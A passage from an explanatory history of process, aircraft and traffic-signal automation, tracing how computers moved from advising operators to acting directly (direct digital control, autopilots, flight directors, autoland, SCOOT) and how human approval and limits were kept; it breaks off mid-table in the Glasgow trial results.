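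### Direct digital control

In all these arrangements, analogue controllers still moved most of the valves. In *direct digital control*, one computer replaces a whole group of them. Kloch and Schoeffler (1964), in *Direct digital control at the threshold*, explain that the computer reads each variable in turn and first checks that it is within safe limits. If it isn't, the computer sounds an alarm and returns control to the operator. Otherwise it subtracts the reading from the set point to get the error, and calculates how far to move the valve:

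Δ*m* = *A* × (present error) + *B* × (previous error).

Here Δ*m* is the change in the valve's position, and *A* and *B* are constants that engineers choose for each loop. Suppose a heating valve has *A* = 2.5 and *B* = −2, and the set point is 200 °C. The temperature was 196 °C at the last reading and is now 198 °C, so the error has fallen from 4 to 2. The formula gives 2.5 × 2 − 2 × 4 = −3, and the computer closes the valve by three steps. The liquid is still too cold, but it is warming quickly, so reducing the heat now helps to avoid an overshoot.

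The computer repeats this short calculation for every loop, about once a second for a flow and once every ten seconds for a temperature. It moves the valves itself, but it has less discretion than the computer at Port Arthur, which could trade off one product or cost against another. Its set points come either from an operator, as in other supervisory control, or from a separate computer.

Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) began work on such a system in 1959 for its soda ash plant at Fleetwood, Lancashire. According to Bennett, its Ferranti computer handled 224 measurements and 98 control loops, started in November 1962 and ran for three years. Engineers at the American company Monsanto heard of the project and ran their own system first, in a three-month trial that began in March 1962 at Texas City, Texas. They used an RW-300 to control ten loops on a distillation column. Kloch and Schoeffler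 report that every loop responded at least as well as it had under analogue control, and most responded faster and more smoothly. The study estimated that a 200-loop system would save $500 to $1,000 per loop in equipment. The trial showed that the method worked, but it was too short to show how often a computer would break down over years of service.

Breakdowns mattered far more than before, because the failure of a shared computer can stop the entire process and spoil a good deal of product, while the failure of an analogue controller affects only one loop. Holding everything at its last setting also gives less protection. The stepping motors that Kloch and Schoeffler proposed for moving valves would stay in position if the signals stopped, but a frozen valve cannot respond if the feed turns cold, whereas a controller with a frozen set point still adjusts its valve. Potential users wanted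 the computer to be available 99.95 per cent of the time, which allows about four hours of failure a year. Kloch and Schoeffler estimated that existing computers would have to become about ten times more reliable to meet this requirement.

Many early plants kept analogue controllers as a back-up for their critical loops. Manufacturers adapted these to take over automatically if the computer failed to update its output within a set time, so the protection didn't depend on an operator noticing the fault. Bennett adds that the established instrument companies promoted this arrangement strongly, since it kept up demand for the controllers that the computer was supposed to replace.

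## Aircraft: instruments that direct the pilot and autopilots that fly

Aircraft designers, like refinery engineers, could send the same calculation to a person or a machine. A steering command could move a needle in front of the pilot or move the aircraft's controls directly. Bomber crews of the 1930s and 1940s used both methods.

### The bombardier's needle

A bomb keeps moving forward as it falls. One dropped from 6,000 metres takes about 35 seconds to reach the ground, so at an aircraft speed of 100 metres a second it lands about 3.5 kilometres ahead of the release point, ignoring air resistance. An error of one degree in the aircraft's course moves the point of impact about 60 metres to one side. The bombardier's sight could calculate when to release the bomb, allowing for speed, height, wind and air resistance, but someone had to fly the aircraft along the right line.

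At first the bombardier and the pilot steered the aircraft together on the bombing run. Searle explains in *The bombsight war* (1989) that the bombardier tracked the target through the sight and pressed buttons that moved a needle on the pilot's panel, the *pilot direction indicator*. The pilot turned left or right to follow the needle, while staying level at exactly the height and airspeed the bombardier had chosen.

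The method often failed because each person's errors made the other's job harder. If the pilot let the speed or height slip, the target moved in the sight and the bombardier had to chase it. If the bombardier tracked unsteadily, the needle wavered, and a pilot who followed it flew an unsteady course, which made the target even harder to track. Delay would have added to the problem, because by the time the pilot had noticed the needle and the aircraft had begun to turn, the bombardier might already have pressed the button again, and the aircraft would swing too far. Accurate bombing required an expert pilot and an expert bombardier who worked well together, which according to Searle was the exception in combat.

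The Sperry Gyroscope Company connected its S-1 bombsight electrically to its A-5 autopilot. Once the bombing run began, the pilot handed over control, and the bombardier flew the aircraft by keeping the sight on the target. The autopilot held the aircraft steady and made the turns. At the calculated release point, the sight alerted the bombardier and dropped the bomb. A person still chose and tracked the target, but the control loop now included one person instead of two.

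The link between bombsight and autopilot worked only as well as the autopilot. Sperry's rival, Carl L. Norden Inc., made the more famous Mark XV sight and developed its own autopilot for it. To stop the aircraft from swinging back and forth, Norden fitted the autopilot with shock absorbers, which also made it slow to respond to gusts and to the bombsight. Searle judged that it flew no better than an ordinary commercial autopilot. Searle credits Sperry's sight and autopilot with unprecedented accuracy, but several of the people interviewed for the article had worked at Sperry. The US Army cancelled the Sperry contracts in November 1943, after an air force general reported that Sperry's equipment was less accurate than Norden's. For the rest of the war, the standard combination was the Norden sight and Honeywell's C-1 autopilot, which used electronic circuits from Sperry's design.

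Postwar evaluations found that high-altitude precision bombing had been much less effective than people believed during the war. Searle attributes this mainly to the weather over Europe. Wiring the bombsight to the autopilot removed the pilot's errors, but it didn't help a bombardier who couldn't see the target.

### From gyroscope to control surface

On 18 June 1914 (AASHTO, *June 18, 1914*, 2014), the American Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an autopilot at an aeroplane safety competition on the Seine near Paris. Invention & Technology's *Flying Blind* describes how he flew low over the crowd with both hands in the air while a mechanic climbed out along the lower wing. The mechanic's weight should have tipped the aircraft over, but the autopilot kept the wings nearly level. Finally, both men walked out onto the wings, leaving the cockpit empty. The jury awarded Sperry 50,000 francs.

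Sperry's device relied on gyroscopes. A heavy, fast-spinning wheel keeps its direction in space, so when the aircraft tilts, it tilts around the wheel. The angle between the two shows how far the aircraft has moved from level. This angle switched on servomotors, which are motors that move something to a required position. One worked the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that roll an aircraft, and another worked the elevators, the surfaces that raise or lower its nose. As the aircraft came level again, the angle shrank and the correction ended. A pendulum would have been simpler, but it would not have worked because in a banked turn it hangs towards the cabin floor rather than the ground.

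The French military tested Sperry's device during the First World War and found that it was too heavy and hindered the sharp manoeuvres that could save a pilot in combat. Sperry and his backers turned to gyroscopic instruments that only gave the pilot information. Their turn indicator of 1917 had a needle that moved when the aircraft turned and pointed straight up when it didn't.

Pilots needed the turn indicator because their senses misled them in cloud. An aircraft left to itself gradually banks and turns, and its nose drops. The pilot can't feel the bank, but notices the rising speed, concludes that the aircraft is diving and pulls back on the stick, which tightens the turn into a spiral. The indicator showed what was happening, but it could only help pilots who believed it, and many didn't. They saw that it worked in clear air and decided that it went wrong in clouds. Charles Lindbergh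 had to bail out of mail planes twice in 1926, which taught him to trust the needle completely and ignore his senses.

The autopilot returned in the early 1930s, when pilots had to navigate, listen to the radio and watch a growing number of instruments at once. Its main technical problem was drift: friction in the pivots slowly turned the gyroscope, so the autopilot would hold the aircraft at the wrong angle. Sperry's A-2 autopilot corrected this with pendulums, which responded to the unbanked turn that the drift produced. Wiley Post insisted on a prototype for his solo flight around the world in 1933. It flew the aircraft while he navigated or dozed, and he finished in less than eight days. Airliners began using the A-2 in 1934, mainly to give pilots a break of ten or fifteen minutes, because it could not keep an aircraft on course for hours.

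These autopilots responded only to the size of an error, so they tended to overcorrect in rough air. The A-5 also responded to how fast the error was changing and how fast that rate was changing, so it could ease off a correction before the wings were level instead of letting the aircraft roll past level.

As in a refinery, engineers then added outer loops that supplied the set points for the inner ones. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, traces this progression from autopilots that only kept the wings level to ones that held a chosen heading and altitude, and then to ones that followed a radio beam. The beams from a navigation station become very narrow close to it, and early autopilots that followed them turned so abruptly there that pilots went back to selecting headings themselves to give their passengers a smooth ride.

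Wiener and Curry described aircraft control as nested loops. The innermost includes the yaw damper, which suppresses a side-to-side oscillation that is usually too fast for a person to control. The machine acted most independently in these inner loops, where it also had the least discretion. Further out are steering and navigation, which either the pilot or the autopilot can do. The outermost loop contains occasional decisions, such as choosing an airport to divert to based on weather, runways, fuel prices and passenger facilities. Wiener and Curry predicted that such decisions would always stay with the pilot, partly because of legal liability and social pressure.

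### The flight director

On 20 September 1948, Aviation Week (1948) announced Sperry's Zero Reader, an instrument meant to simplify flying without a view outside. It was an early *flight director*, a cockpit instrument that computes and displays the steering needed but leaves the pilot to carry it out.

Instruments that direct the pilot were used mainly in landing approaches. The instrument landing system sends out two radio beams from the runway. The localizer marks the runway's centre line, and the glide path marks the correct slope down to it. An ordinary meter shows a pilot how far the aircraft is from each beam, but not how to steer back to it. A pilot to the left of the centre line has to turn right, then start turning back before reaching the line to avoid flying across it. To judge when to turn back, the pilot has to combine readings from the meter, the compass and the artificial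 horizon, which shows how steeply the aircraft is banked.

The Zero Reader did the combining. It had one bar for left and right and another for up and down, and the pilot flew so as to keep both centred. A British military manual, *The Zero Reader Flight Director, Type Z.L.2*, explains the left-right bar with an example that reduces to

*D* = *b* − *r* − *h*.

Here *D* is the steering command, and a positive value means "fly right". The aircraft's distance to the left of the beam is *b*, its bank to the right is *r*, and *h* is the angle by which it points to the right of the runway's direction. The computer converts all three into electrical signals of comparable size. The manual's figures, in arbitrary units, follow an aircraft as it joins the beam:

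| What the aircraft is doing | *b* | *r* | *h* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying level, parallel to the beam and left of it | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Banking right | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Flying level towards the beam | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Banking left to join the beam | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Flying along the beam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At first the bar shows a command of 5 to the right. The pilot banks until the bar returns to zero. As the aircraft turns towards the beam, *h* grows and *b* shrinks, so the pilot has to reduce the bank, and later bank the other way, to keep the bar centred. The pilot only has to keep the bar at zero to fly a smooth curve onto the centre line.

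A centred bar shows only that the pilot is applying the right correction. In the second row of the table, the bar reads zero although the aircraft is no closer to the beam. For this reason, the manual calls the Zero Reader a "demand instrument" and requires pilots to check the ordinary instruments frequently during an approach. Its designers also limited the signals so that the bars could never direct the pilot to make a dangerous change of attitude.

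Flight directors let pilots of average ability fly very precisely, according to Billings, but some people worried that pilots would stop looking at the raw data. Billings cites a Delta Air Lines DC-9 that hit a sea wall short of the runway at Boston in very poor visibility. Investigators believed that the crew had followed a flight director set to the wrong mode, "attitude" instead of "approach", without adequately checking the beams themselves. The system was advisory because the crew moved the controls throughout, but they could still steer wrongly by following its commands.

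### One signal, two uses

The value of *D* is a voltage that can push a bar to the right or drive a servomotor that banks the aircraft to the right. In *Principles for the Design of Advanced Flight Director Systems*, a study for NASA, Weir, Klein and McRuer (1971) reported that some designers made flight directors by displaying an autopilot's output, which let pilots use the display to check on the autopilot. Ideally, the signals to the servo and the display would differ only in strength.

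A signal that suits a servo doesn't always suit a pilot. An autopilot can remove a small, persistent error by adding it up over time and correcting for the total. If a flight director did the same, and the aircraft sat one unit off the beam for 20 seconds while the pilot was busy, the total would reach 20. When the pilot flew back to the beam, the director's bar would still indicate a correction, although the aircraft was where it should be. Weir and colleagues therefore recommended leaving this total out of the flight director.

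They found a different problem in the up-down bar, which in its basic form added the aircraft's distance from the glide path to the angle of its nose. If the aircraft was too low but its nose was raised by the right amount, the two cancelled out and the bar was centred. Usually the aircraft would then be climbing back to the glide path, but if a downdraught cancelled the climb, it stayed too low and the bar stayed centred. The solution was to let the nose-angle signal fade over about ten seconds, so that only the distance from the glide path counted in the long run.

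Weir and colleagues also worked out how a bar should respond to the controls. The bar is easiest to follow if a steady movement of the control makes it move at a steady speed, because the pilot can then apply more control the further the bar is from the centre. If the bar keeps accelerating instead, the pilot has to anticipate its position, which takes more effort and makes control slower and less accurate. With a servo, engineers can build this anticipation into the circuit, as the A-5's designers did.

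Sperry had used people in place of servos before. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, describes the company's T-6 of 1930, a mechanical computer for aiming anti-aircraft guns. Most of its nine operators turned a crank to match one pointer to another, which passed a number from one part of the machine to the next. Sperry called them "manual servo-mechanisms" and thought that in many cases a group of operators was easier to rely on than motors. Motors had already replaced two of the operators needed for the previous model.

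The company maintained that the work took little skill or judgement. Mindell disagrees, because the data were noisy and even an untrained operator could recognise and ignore an impossible reading, whereas a motor would have followed it and might have jammed the mechanism. If Mindell is right, a person following a pointer contributes some judgement, provided they are willing to ignore obviously wrong readings.

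### Automatic landing

An autopilot that can follow the two radio beams can bring an aircraft almost to the runway. To land, it must also control the engines' power and perform the *flare*, raising the nose in the last few seconds to slow the descent. Air & Space's *The First Autolanding* describes the first known automatic landing, in which a Fokker descended past five radio beacons and landed at an American airfield without help from its crew. Two of the men involved, Crane and Holloman, won the 1937 Mackay Trophy for it.

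Automatic landing reached passengers on 10 June 1965, when a British European Airways Trident with eighty of them on board flared automatically at Heathrow. The Air Registration Board had approved the system a week earlier, according to the trade journal item *Ear-to-ground* (1965). Airways' *World's First Automatic Landing* treats this flight as the first automatic landing in scheduled service. *The first autoland in commercial service?*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, describes it only as an automatic flare in fair weather, and dates the Trident's first fully automatic landings to tests in March 1964. *The Boeing/Bendix Automatic Landing System for the 707 Aircraft* (1965) described an American system that the aviation authorities had already certified.

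The weather mattered because it affected whether a pilot could take over in time when an autopilot failed. A refinery computer could fail safely by leaving every set point where it was, but an aircraft close to the ground can't hold its last setting for long. An airliner descending at 3 metres a second is five seconds from the runway at a height of 15 metres. In clear weather a pilot might notice a fault and take over in that time, but in fog the pilot would first have to find the runway.

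Engineers dealt with this by installing more than one autopilot channel. A single channel can develop a fault and go on steering. With two channels, a comparator can detect that they disagree, but it can't tell which is wrong, so it disconnects both and gives control back to the pilot. With three, the two that agree can outvote the third and the landing carries on. Suppose that each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a landing, and that the failures are independent:

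- a single channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of steering the aircraft wrongly;
- a pair has about a 2 in 10,000 chance of disconnecting;
- a set of three has about a 3 in 100 million chance of losing two channels.

A two-channel system therefore disconnects twice as often as a single channel fails, which is worthwhile only if the pilot has time to intervene. The Trident's history fits this reasoning. The system approved in 1965 had two channels. *Trident Autoland*, another forum discussion, dates the first approval for landings with three channels to September 1968, and approvals to land in the poorest visibility to 1972 and 1975. The Vickers VC10 had two monitored autopilots and switched automatically to the second if the first failed. Its designers had expected this arrangement to be lighter and cheaper than three channels, but the difference was small.

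Unusually, the French Caravelle won approval in 1967 to land in very poor visibility with a single autopilot channel. Contributors to the first forum discussion attribute this partly to its gentle handling in the flare. A forum is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible, since an aircraft that needs less correction near the ground should be safer if its autopilot fails.

Some specialists wanted the pilot to keep flying through the landing with the help of a head-up display, which projects flight information into the pilot's view of the runway. Their opponents thought that a pilot who intervened in an automatic landing could only add errors. Wiener and Curry reported that by 1980 some European airlines had adopted a compromise in which the autopilot landed the aircraft and the pilot monitored the landing with a head-up display.

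### Monitoring the machine and monitoring the pilot

Wiener and Curry distinguished automatic control from automatic monitoring, which helps to explain accidents in which both were present. They associated flying by hand with high workload and fatigue, and highly automated flying with boredom, complacency and a loss of skill. Automating the monitoring as well does not necessarily solve the problems of highly automated flying, even though a machine doesn't get bored. Their main example was an Eastern Airlines L-1011 that crashed in the Florida Everglades in December 1972.

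The aircraft was approaching Miami on a clear night when a light meant to confirm that the landing gear was down failed to come on. Controllers sent the aircraft west at 2,000 feet, and the autopilot flew it while the crew investigated. The captain and first officer took out the light fitting to check the bulb and had trouble putting it back. They didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged and that the aircraft was slowly spiralling down. An altitude alert chimed in the cockpit, loudly enough for the voice recorder to pick it up. A radar operator in Miami saw the descent and asked the crew an ambiguous question. The crew flew into the ground without realising they had left 2,000 feet.

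The automatic control had stopped, and the automatic monitor had worked, but it only made a sound, which the crew had to notice and act on. Wiener and Curry complained that autopilots fail so "gracefully" that a crew may not notice until the aircraft is far off course. On another flight, a Pan American 707 cruising at 36,000 feet lost 30,000 feet after its autopilot quietly disengaged.

It was unclear whether adding more alarms would help. The Boeing 707 had 188 warnings and alerts, and the larger 747 had 455. Pilots sometimes ignored correct warnings and obeyed false ones. On one approach, a ground proximity warning went off three times, but the captain carried on, crossed the start of the runway 61 knots too fast and ran off the far end. In another case, a Texas International DC-9 was about to lift off at Denver when a false stall warning led the crew to abandon the take-off, and the aircraft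 overran the runway. Wiener and Curry observed that if this decision had been automatic, it would have been "in the hands of some distant software designer".

Crashes into terrain fell sharply after the United States required ground-proximity warnings in the mid-1970s, although Wiener and Curry acknowledged that nobody could know how many aircraft the device had saved. The warning system remained advisory, as did later collision-avoidance equipment.

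Some monitors acted on their own. If an engine fails on take-off, its propeller causes a lot of drag until someone turns the blades edge-on to the air, which pilots call feathering. A pilot in a hurry may shut down the wrong engine, so designers built a device that senses a loss of power and automatically feathers the correct propeller. On a Swift Aire Nord 262 leaving Los Angeles, a broken hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism made the device feather the right-hand propeller while its engine was working normally. This led the crew to shut down the left engine, the kind of mistake the device was meant to prevent, and the aircraft ditched in the Pacific with loss of life. If the same fault had only triggered an alarm, the crew would still have had two working engines and a chance to check them.

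### The Airbus A320

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, had computers that monitored and limited the pilot's commands. In older airliners, mechanical or hydraulic linkages connected the pilot's controls to the control surfaces. The A320 replaced these with *fly-by-wire*, in which the controls send electrical signals to computers, which then signal the machinery that moves the surfaces. Even when the pilot flies "by hand", the computer receives each stick movement as a message and acts on it, which reverses the arrangement with a flight director, where the pilot acts on the machine's message.

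Designers can use this position between the pilot and the control surfaces to make the aircraft feel harder to handle as it nears a safe limit, which warns the pilot but still lets them go further, or to make the limit impossible to cross. The industry called both "envelope protection", but Billings thought "envelope limitation" was a better name for the second. For example, if a computer limits bank to 60 degrees and the pilot demands 75, the aircraft banks only to 60.

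A firm limit helps in an emergency because a frightened pilot can maneuver as hard as is safe without judging where the danger begins. But the designers have to set the limit years in advance, and a pilot may need to risk damaging the aircraft to avoid hitting something. Whether firm limits save lives overall depends on how often pilots would exceed them by mistake compared with how often they would need to exceed them on purpose.

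The computers have little discretion in this arrangement, since they follow the pilot's commands up to a fixed boundary. But at the boundary they have authority in the National Research Council's sense, because the pilot can't override them. Billings was also concerned that pilots who believe the computers will protect them might become less careful about the limits. The computers also took over adjustments that pilots used to make after changing engine power, and pilots lost some of the feel in the controls that they had used to judge what the aircraft was doing.

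Automation can keep an aircraft within its limits without keeping it on the right path. Billings lists an Indian Airlines A320 accident during a landing at Bangalore among those in which the automation worked as designed, but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances.

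## Road signals: from timing plans checked by engineers to signals set by computer

Most of a city's hundreds of traffic lights have nobody watching them on site, whereas a pilot can watch an autopilot. From the early 1960s, engineers connected these lights to central computers. Some programs calculated timings for an engineer to check and load, while others changed the lights directly.

Setting a traffic light is the action that matters here, even though red and green are messages to drivers, because drivers have a legal duty to obey a red light whatever they think of its timing. They don't always obey readily, though. Taylor (1963), in *An Analysis of Computer Application to Traffic Control Systems*, describes a New York experiment in which a computer stopped traffic for about ten seconds at a time to create gaps in a dense stream. Drivers saw no danger and were slow to stop until a police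 officer stood at the light.

Engineers time a group of signals with three kinds of number. The *cycle time* is how long a junction takes to run through its whole sequence once. The *split* divides the cycle among the *stages*, each of which gives green to a particular set of movements. The *offset* is the delay between the start of green at one junction and at the next. If two junctions are 300 metres apart and cars travel at 10 metres a second, an offset of 30 seconds lets a group of cars pass both without stopping. Cars going the other way may have to stop. With a 90-second cycle and 45 seconds of green, a group that leaves the second junction as its light turns green reaches the first junction 15 seconds after the light there has turned red.

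### Toronto's central computer

In 1959 the council of Metropolitan Toronto authorised a pilot study of computer control. According to the City of Toronto's history of its signals, the only equipment on the market was specialised and analogue, and using it would have meant replacing signal controllers at great cost. A research report suggested a general-purpose digital computer instead. Some people doubted it could do the job, so engineers tried it on 15 signals, with methods that ranged from pre-set to fully traffic-responsive timings.

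In the pilot Taylor describes, radar detectors above the road counted vehicles and sent the counts over telephone lines. Every two seconds the computer read the counts, the state of each signal and the time, and worked out whether any light should change. If so, it sent a pulse to the controller at the junction, then checked that the light had changed. For each junction it held a table that included the shortest and longest green allowed. Delays fell by 11 per cent on average in the evening rush hour and 25 per cent in the morning.

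While the computer controlled the signals, a light changed only when the computer sent a pulse. If the computer failed, each junction went back to its own controller, which ran on a timer. The signals needed this backup because a light stuck on red would soon block a street, whereas refinery engineers could leave a failed computer's last set points in place for a while.

The project's chief engineer told Taylor that the computer would run "hands-off". The operator would mainly supervise and coordinate repairs, and traffic engineers would write and revise the control programs. Taylor still wanted operators to be able to take back control of one junction or a whole district, because the programs would not cover every situation.

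Toronto installed its full-scale computer in June 1963. Problems delayed full operation until 1964, according to Toronto Public Library's *Remembering Toronto's First Automated Traffic Lights* (2019). The first phase required 1,000 vehicle detectors. Hewton (1968) reported in *The Metropolitan Toronto Traffic Control Signal System* that after four years' work the computer controlled about 500 of the area's 850 signals for an average of 15 hours a day, and that journeys took about 10 per cent less time.

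Because the computer could run any method of control, engineers could compare methods on the same streets. Toronto's traffic commissioner, Cass, reported the results in *Signal Networks*. Engineers first coordinated 159 signals on nine routes with pre-set timings. Compared with "random" operation, in which nobody had coordinated the signals, travel time fell by 11.4 per cent on average and the number of stops fell by 43.8 per cent. Travel time fell by between 6.3 and 25.8 per cent on eight routes, but rose by 7.5 per cent on Yonge Street, the longest.

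Next, the engineers treated three of the routes as part of a grid, taking the cross streets into account as well, and let the detectors trigger changes of timing plan. They then used the computer to improve the grid's timings. The table shows the change in travel time compared with random operation.

| Route | Pre-set timings | Responsive grid | Improved responsive grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| University Avenue | −21.2% | −16.8% | −30.4% |
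| Yonge Street | +7.5% | +0.8% | −0.7% |
| Mount Pleasant Road and Jarvis Street | −18.4% | −10.6% | −16.7% |

The comparison can't isolate the effect of responding to traffic, because the engineers introduced the grid at the same time and traffic grew by 9.6 per cent between the first and last tests. Still, coordination with pre-set timings had already produced most of the gain on two of the three routes. Responsive control helped more clearly at crowded junctions. When the computer varied the split from cycle to cycle in the morning rush, congested cycles fell by 40 per cent.

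Much larger figures have also been published. The abstract of *Metropolitan Toronto Traffic Surveillance and Control System* (Hewton, 1969) gives trip times 73 per cent shorter on main roads, 86 per cent fewer involuntary stops and 12 per cent fewer accidents, "even without fully traffic-responsive operation". The travel-time figure is almost certainly a mistake. Cass measured an average speed of 17.1 miles an hour before coordination and 19.4 after it. A 73 per cent cut in travel time would have raised the average to more than 60 miles an hour on city streets. The figure for stops is nearly double what Cass measured. The accident figure is more believable. Accidents on the nine routes stayed level while accidents generally rose by 10.6 per cent, so the routes had about 10 per cent fewer than expected, though Cass thought this needed further analysis.

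Toronto later wrote a program that calculated new timings from live traffic data. The Metropolitan Toronto Roads & Traffic Department's *Improved Operation of Urban Transportation Systems, Volume 3* (1976) reported that the program worked better than the existing plans in the centre but was much less effective in the suburbs.

### TRANSYT: a plan for an engineer to load

TRANSYT, a program from Britain's Road Research Laboratory, calculated signal timings but did not control the signals. The laboratory's report, *Transyt traffic network study tool* (1969), describes it as a way to find the best fixed timings for a road network with known traffic flows.

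An engineer gave TRANSYT the average flows and a description of the streets. The program's traffic model worked out the queues that a set of timings would cause, and reduced them to a single number, the performance index. TRL's *TRANSYT 13 User Guide* (2008), from the laboratory's successor, expresses the index in money, which amounts to

performance index = (cost of delay × total delay) + (cost of a stop × number of stops).

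TRANSYT then searched for the timings with the lowest index. Like the OPCON controller, it made small changes and kept those that helped, but it tested them on a model instead of a real process, so bad changes did not delay real traffic. Grove (1977), in *A Non-Iterative Method for Urban Traffic Signal Timing*, called this method "hill-climbing" and wanted to replace it because it took so much computing time.

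TRANSYT produced a list of times, which had no effect until an engineer put it into the library of plans in the city's control computer. The computer then ran the plan at set hours. TRANSYT was therefore advisory, like the off-line calculations that refinery operators used as guides, although once a plan was loaded, the computer changed the lights without further approval. Engineering checks could also alter the plans. In Glasgow, staff watched a new set of TRANSYT plans running on the street and made minor changes to some of them.

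Counting traffic, then calculating and checking timing plans, took one or two weeks of work per junction, according to *SCOOT* (Hunt, Robertson and colleagues, 1981). Cities often put this work off, and the old plan kept running until someone replaced it, even as traffic changed. In Leicester, engineers replaced plans that were about six years old at 39 sets of signals, and peak journey times fell by about 16 per cent. Hunt and colleagues inferred that an ageing plan adds 2 or 3 per cent to journey times each year.

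### How SCOOT changes the lights

Early attempts to remedy this by letting the computer respond to traffic by itself worked less well than changing plans by the clock, according to *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999), published by the UK transport department (DETR). The first responsive systems chose a plan from a library according to the measured flows, and the second generation calculated new plans from current counts. Frequent changes of plan disrupted traffic.

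In 1973 the laboratory, by then called the Transport and Road Research Laboratory (TRRL), began work with the companies Ferranti, GEC and Plessey on SCOOT, the Split, Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique. SCOOT has a traffic model like TRANSYT's and similarly tests small changes, keeping those that the model predicts will help. But SCOOT's model uses live measurements, and the system applies its changes directly to the signals.

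SCOOT measures traffic with wire loops buried in the road, usually at the far end of the street from the light, which sense vehicles passing or standing over them. The computer uses these measurements to build a *cyclic flow profile* for each street, a bar chart of how much traffic crosses the loop in each part of the signal cycle. A tall block of bars means that cars arrive in a group, which a well-timed green can let through. If the profile is flat, cars arrive evenly and coordinating the signals can do little for them. SCOOT measures these profiles directly, while TRANSYT has to calculate them from average flows, so errors in its assumptions carry through to the plan.

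SCOOT then predicts the queue at each light, using the approximate time cars take to get there from the loop and whether the light will be red when they arrive. Suppose a car arrives every four seconds during a 40-second red, so that ten are waiting when the light turns green. If cars then leave every two seconds while others keep arriving every four, the queue shrinks by one car every four seconds and clears after 40 seconds. The prediction goes wrong if drivers park or turn off on the way. As one check, SCOOT monitors the loop for standing cars, which suggest that the queue is longer than predicted.

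With these predictions, SCOOT makes three kinds of decision. The table gives their usual limits from DETR's leaflet.

| Decision | How often | Size of one change | What SCOOT tries to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Before every change of stage | 1 to 4 seconds | Relieve the most heavily loaded approach |
| Offset | Once a cycle at each junction | 4 seconds | Reduce queues and stops on the adjoining streets |
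| Cycle time | Every 5 minutes, or 2½ when it is rising fast | 4, 8 or 16 seconds | Keep the busiest junction about 90 per cent full |

To set the split, SCOOT compares the flow on each approach with that approach's capacity. If one road is at 95 per cent of its capacity and the crossing road is at 70, the first should keep its green a little longer. SCOOT makes this change for the current cycle and a smaller change to the stored timings, so a brief surge has little lasting effect, but a steady trend gradually shifts the plan.

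To set a junction's offset, SCOOT compares three options, which are to leave the junction's timings alone, move them all earlier, or move them all later. For each option, it adds up the predicted queues on the streets joining the junction to its neighbours, then chooses the option with the lowest total. Hunt and colleagues found that this reliably gave the best offset for each small area. They thought it likely, but could not prove, that good offsets in every small area also gave good offsets for the whole network.

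Signals that need coordinating must share a cycle time, so SCOOT changes it for a whole group at once. A longer cycle wastes less time on changeovers and lets more traffic through, but it makes people wait longer at red. SCOOT lengthens the cycle when the busiest junction is above about 90 per cent of its capacity and shortens it when every junction has spare capacity.

### Six thousand decisions an hour

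Hunt and colleagues give an example of how many split decisions this involves. In a network of 50 junctions with three stages each and a 90-second cycle, every junction completes 40 cycles an hour, so the total is

50 × 3 × 40 = 6,000 decisions an hour,

or one every 0.6 seconds. Offsets add another 2,000. In the trials about two-thirds of the split decisions were to change nothing, and the rest divided about equally between "earlier" and "later". An operator who had to approve only the changes would still get about 2,000 an hour, or one every 1.8 seconds.

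Even with more operators, a city would have trouble approving SCOOT's decisions by hand. If each approval took ten seconds, 17 people working without a pause could handle all 6,000 split decisions, and six could handle the changes alone. But the decisions come at irregular intervals, and SCOOT makes each one only a few seconds before the light is due to change. Deciding much earlier would mean giving up some of the information that makes the decision useful. The operators would also have little to judge by. For most junctions they would see only the queues SCOOT had predicted, so they would tend to agree with it.

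If SCOOT misses a decision, the stored timings stay as they are. A version that needed operators' approval would therefore leave the signals on something close to a fixed plan whenever the operators fell behind. Unlike Wiener and Curry's imagined weather-avoidance system, SCOOT can't be made advisory just by adding an "approve" button.

By this argument, people cannot approve every decision, but they can still approve larger ones. In Glasgow, one fixed plan ran from 8:15 a.m. to 4:15 p.m. On a network like the one in the example, an engineer who approved such a plan would settle 48,000 changes of stage at once, with weeks to consider them. That was possible because a fixed plan's timings are known in advance. SCOOT's are not, so an engineer can approve beforehand only the rules and limits by which SCOOT chooses them.

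### Small steps as a safeguard

The limits on each change largely replaced an engineer's approval. Hunt and colleagues gave three reasons for preferring small, frequent changes over a series of complete new plans.

Even the best methods of switching from one plan to another cause extra delay for a cycle or more, so a new plan has to run for at least 10 or 15 minutes to make up for it. Choosing that plan requires a traffic forecast for the same period, and random variation makes such forecasts poor. SCOOT only needs to predict traffic a short way ahead. Its mistakes also do less harm. If a faulty loop leads to a bad plan, drivers may be stuck with it for several minutes, but a bad SCOOT decision shifts a signal change by a few seconds, and the next decision can shift it back.

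Small changes can still add up. At four seconds a cycle, the offset at a junction with a 90-second cycle could drift from the best value to the worst, 45 seconds away, in 12 cycles, or 18 minutes. That gives an operator who is watching time to intervene, and SCOOT time to identify a faulty loop and ignore it. But keeping each change small protects better against random errors, which tend to cancel out, than against an error that always pushes the same way.

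Other limits don't depend on SCOOT's calculations. The University of Leeds' *Urban traffic control systems* explains that roadside controllers enforce minimum green times and prevent conflicting movements from getting green together. A SCOOT error can therefore cause a long queue, but it should not send two streams of cars into each other.

Changing signal timings in small steps makes SCOOT slow to react to a sudden change, so a version introduced in 1996 allowed larger steps when cycles were long or an incident had disrupted traffic.

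### The Glasgow and Coventry trials

TRRL tested SCOOT against fixed plans that engineers had just prepared with TRANSYT. This was a demanding test because many cities used plans that were years old. TRANSYT plans had earlier raised average speeds in Glasgow by about 16 per cent over previous methods.

Each method controlled the signals for about ten working days. Four cars drove 16 set routes in each of four periods of the day, at the speed of the surrounding traffic, while on-board equipment recorded the distance covered every second. The researchers corrected for differences in traffic between days where the data allowed, and discarded periods disrupted by events such as a major procession or a widespread signal failure.

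In a 1975 trial of an early version of SCOOT in Glasgow, evening speeds were about 8 per cent higher, with no significant difference at other times. The main trials, in 1979 and 1980, covered 40 signals in central Glasgow and two areas of Coventry, with nine signals on the Foleshill Road and 13 around Spon End.

| Area | Morning peak | Between the peaks | Evening peak | Estimated change in delay over the day |
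|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Glasgow | 1% longer* | 7% shorter | 6% shorter | −12% |
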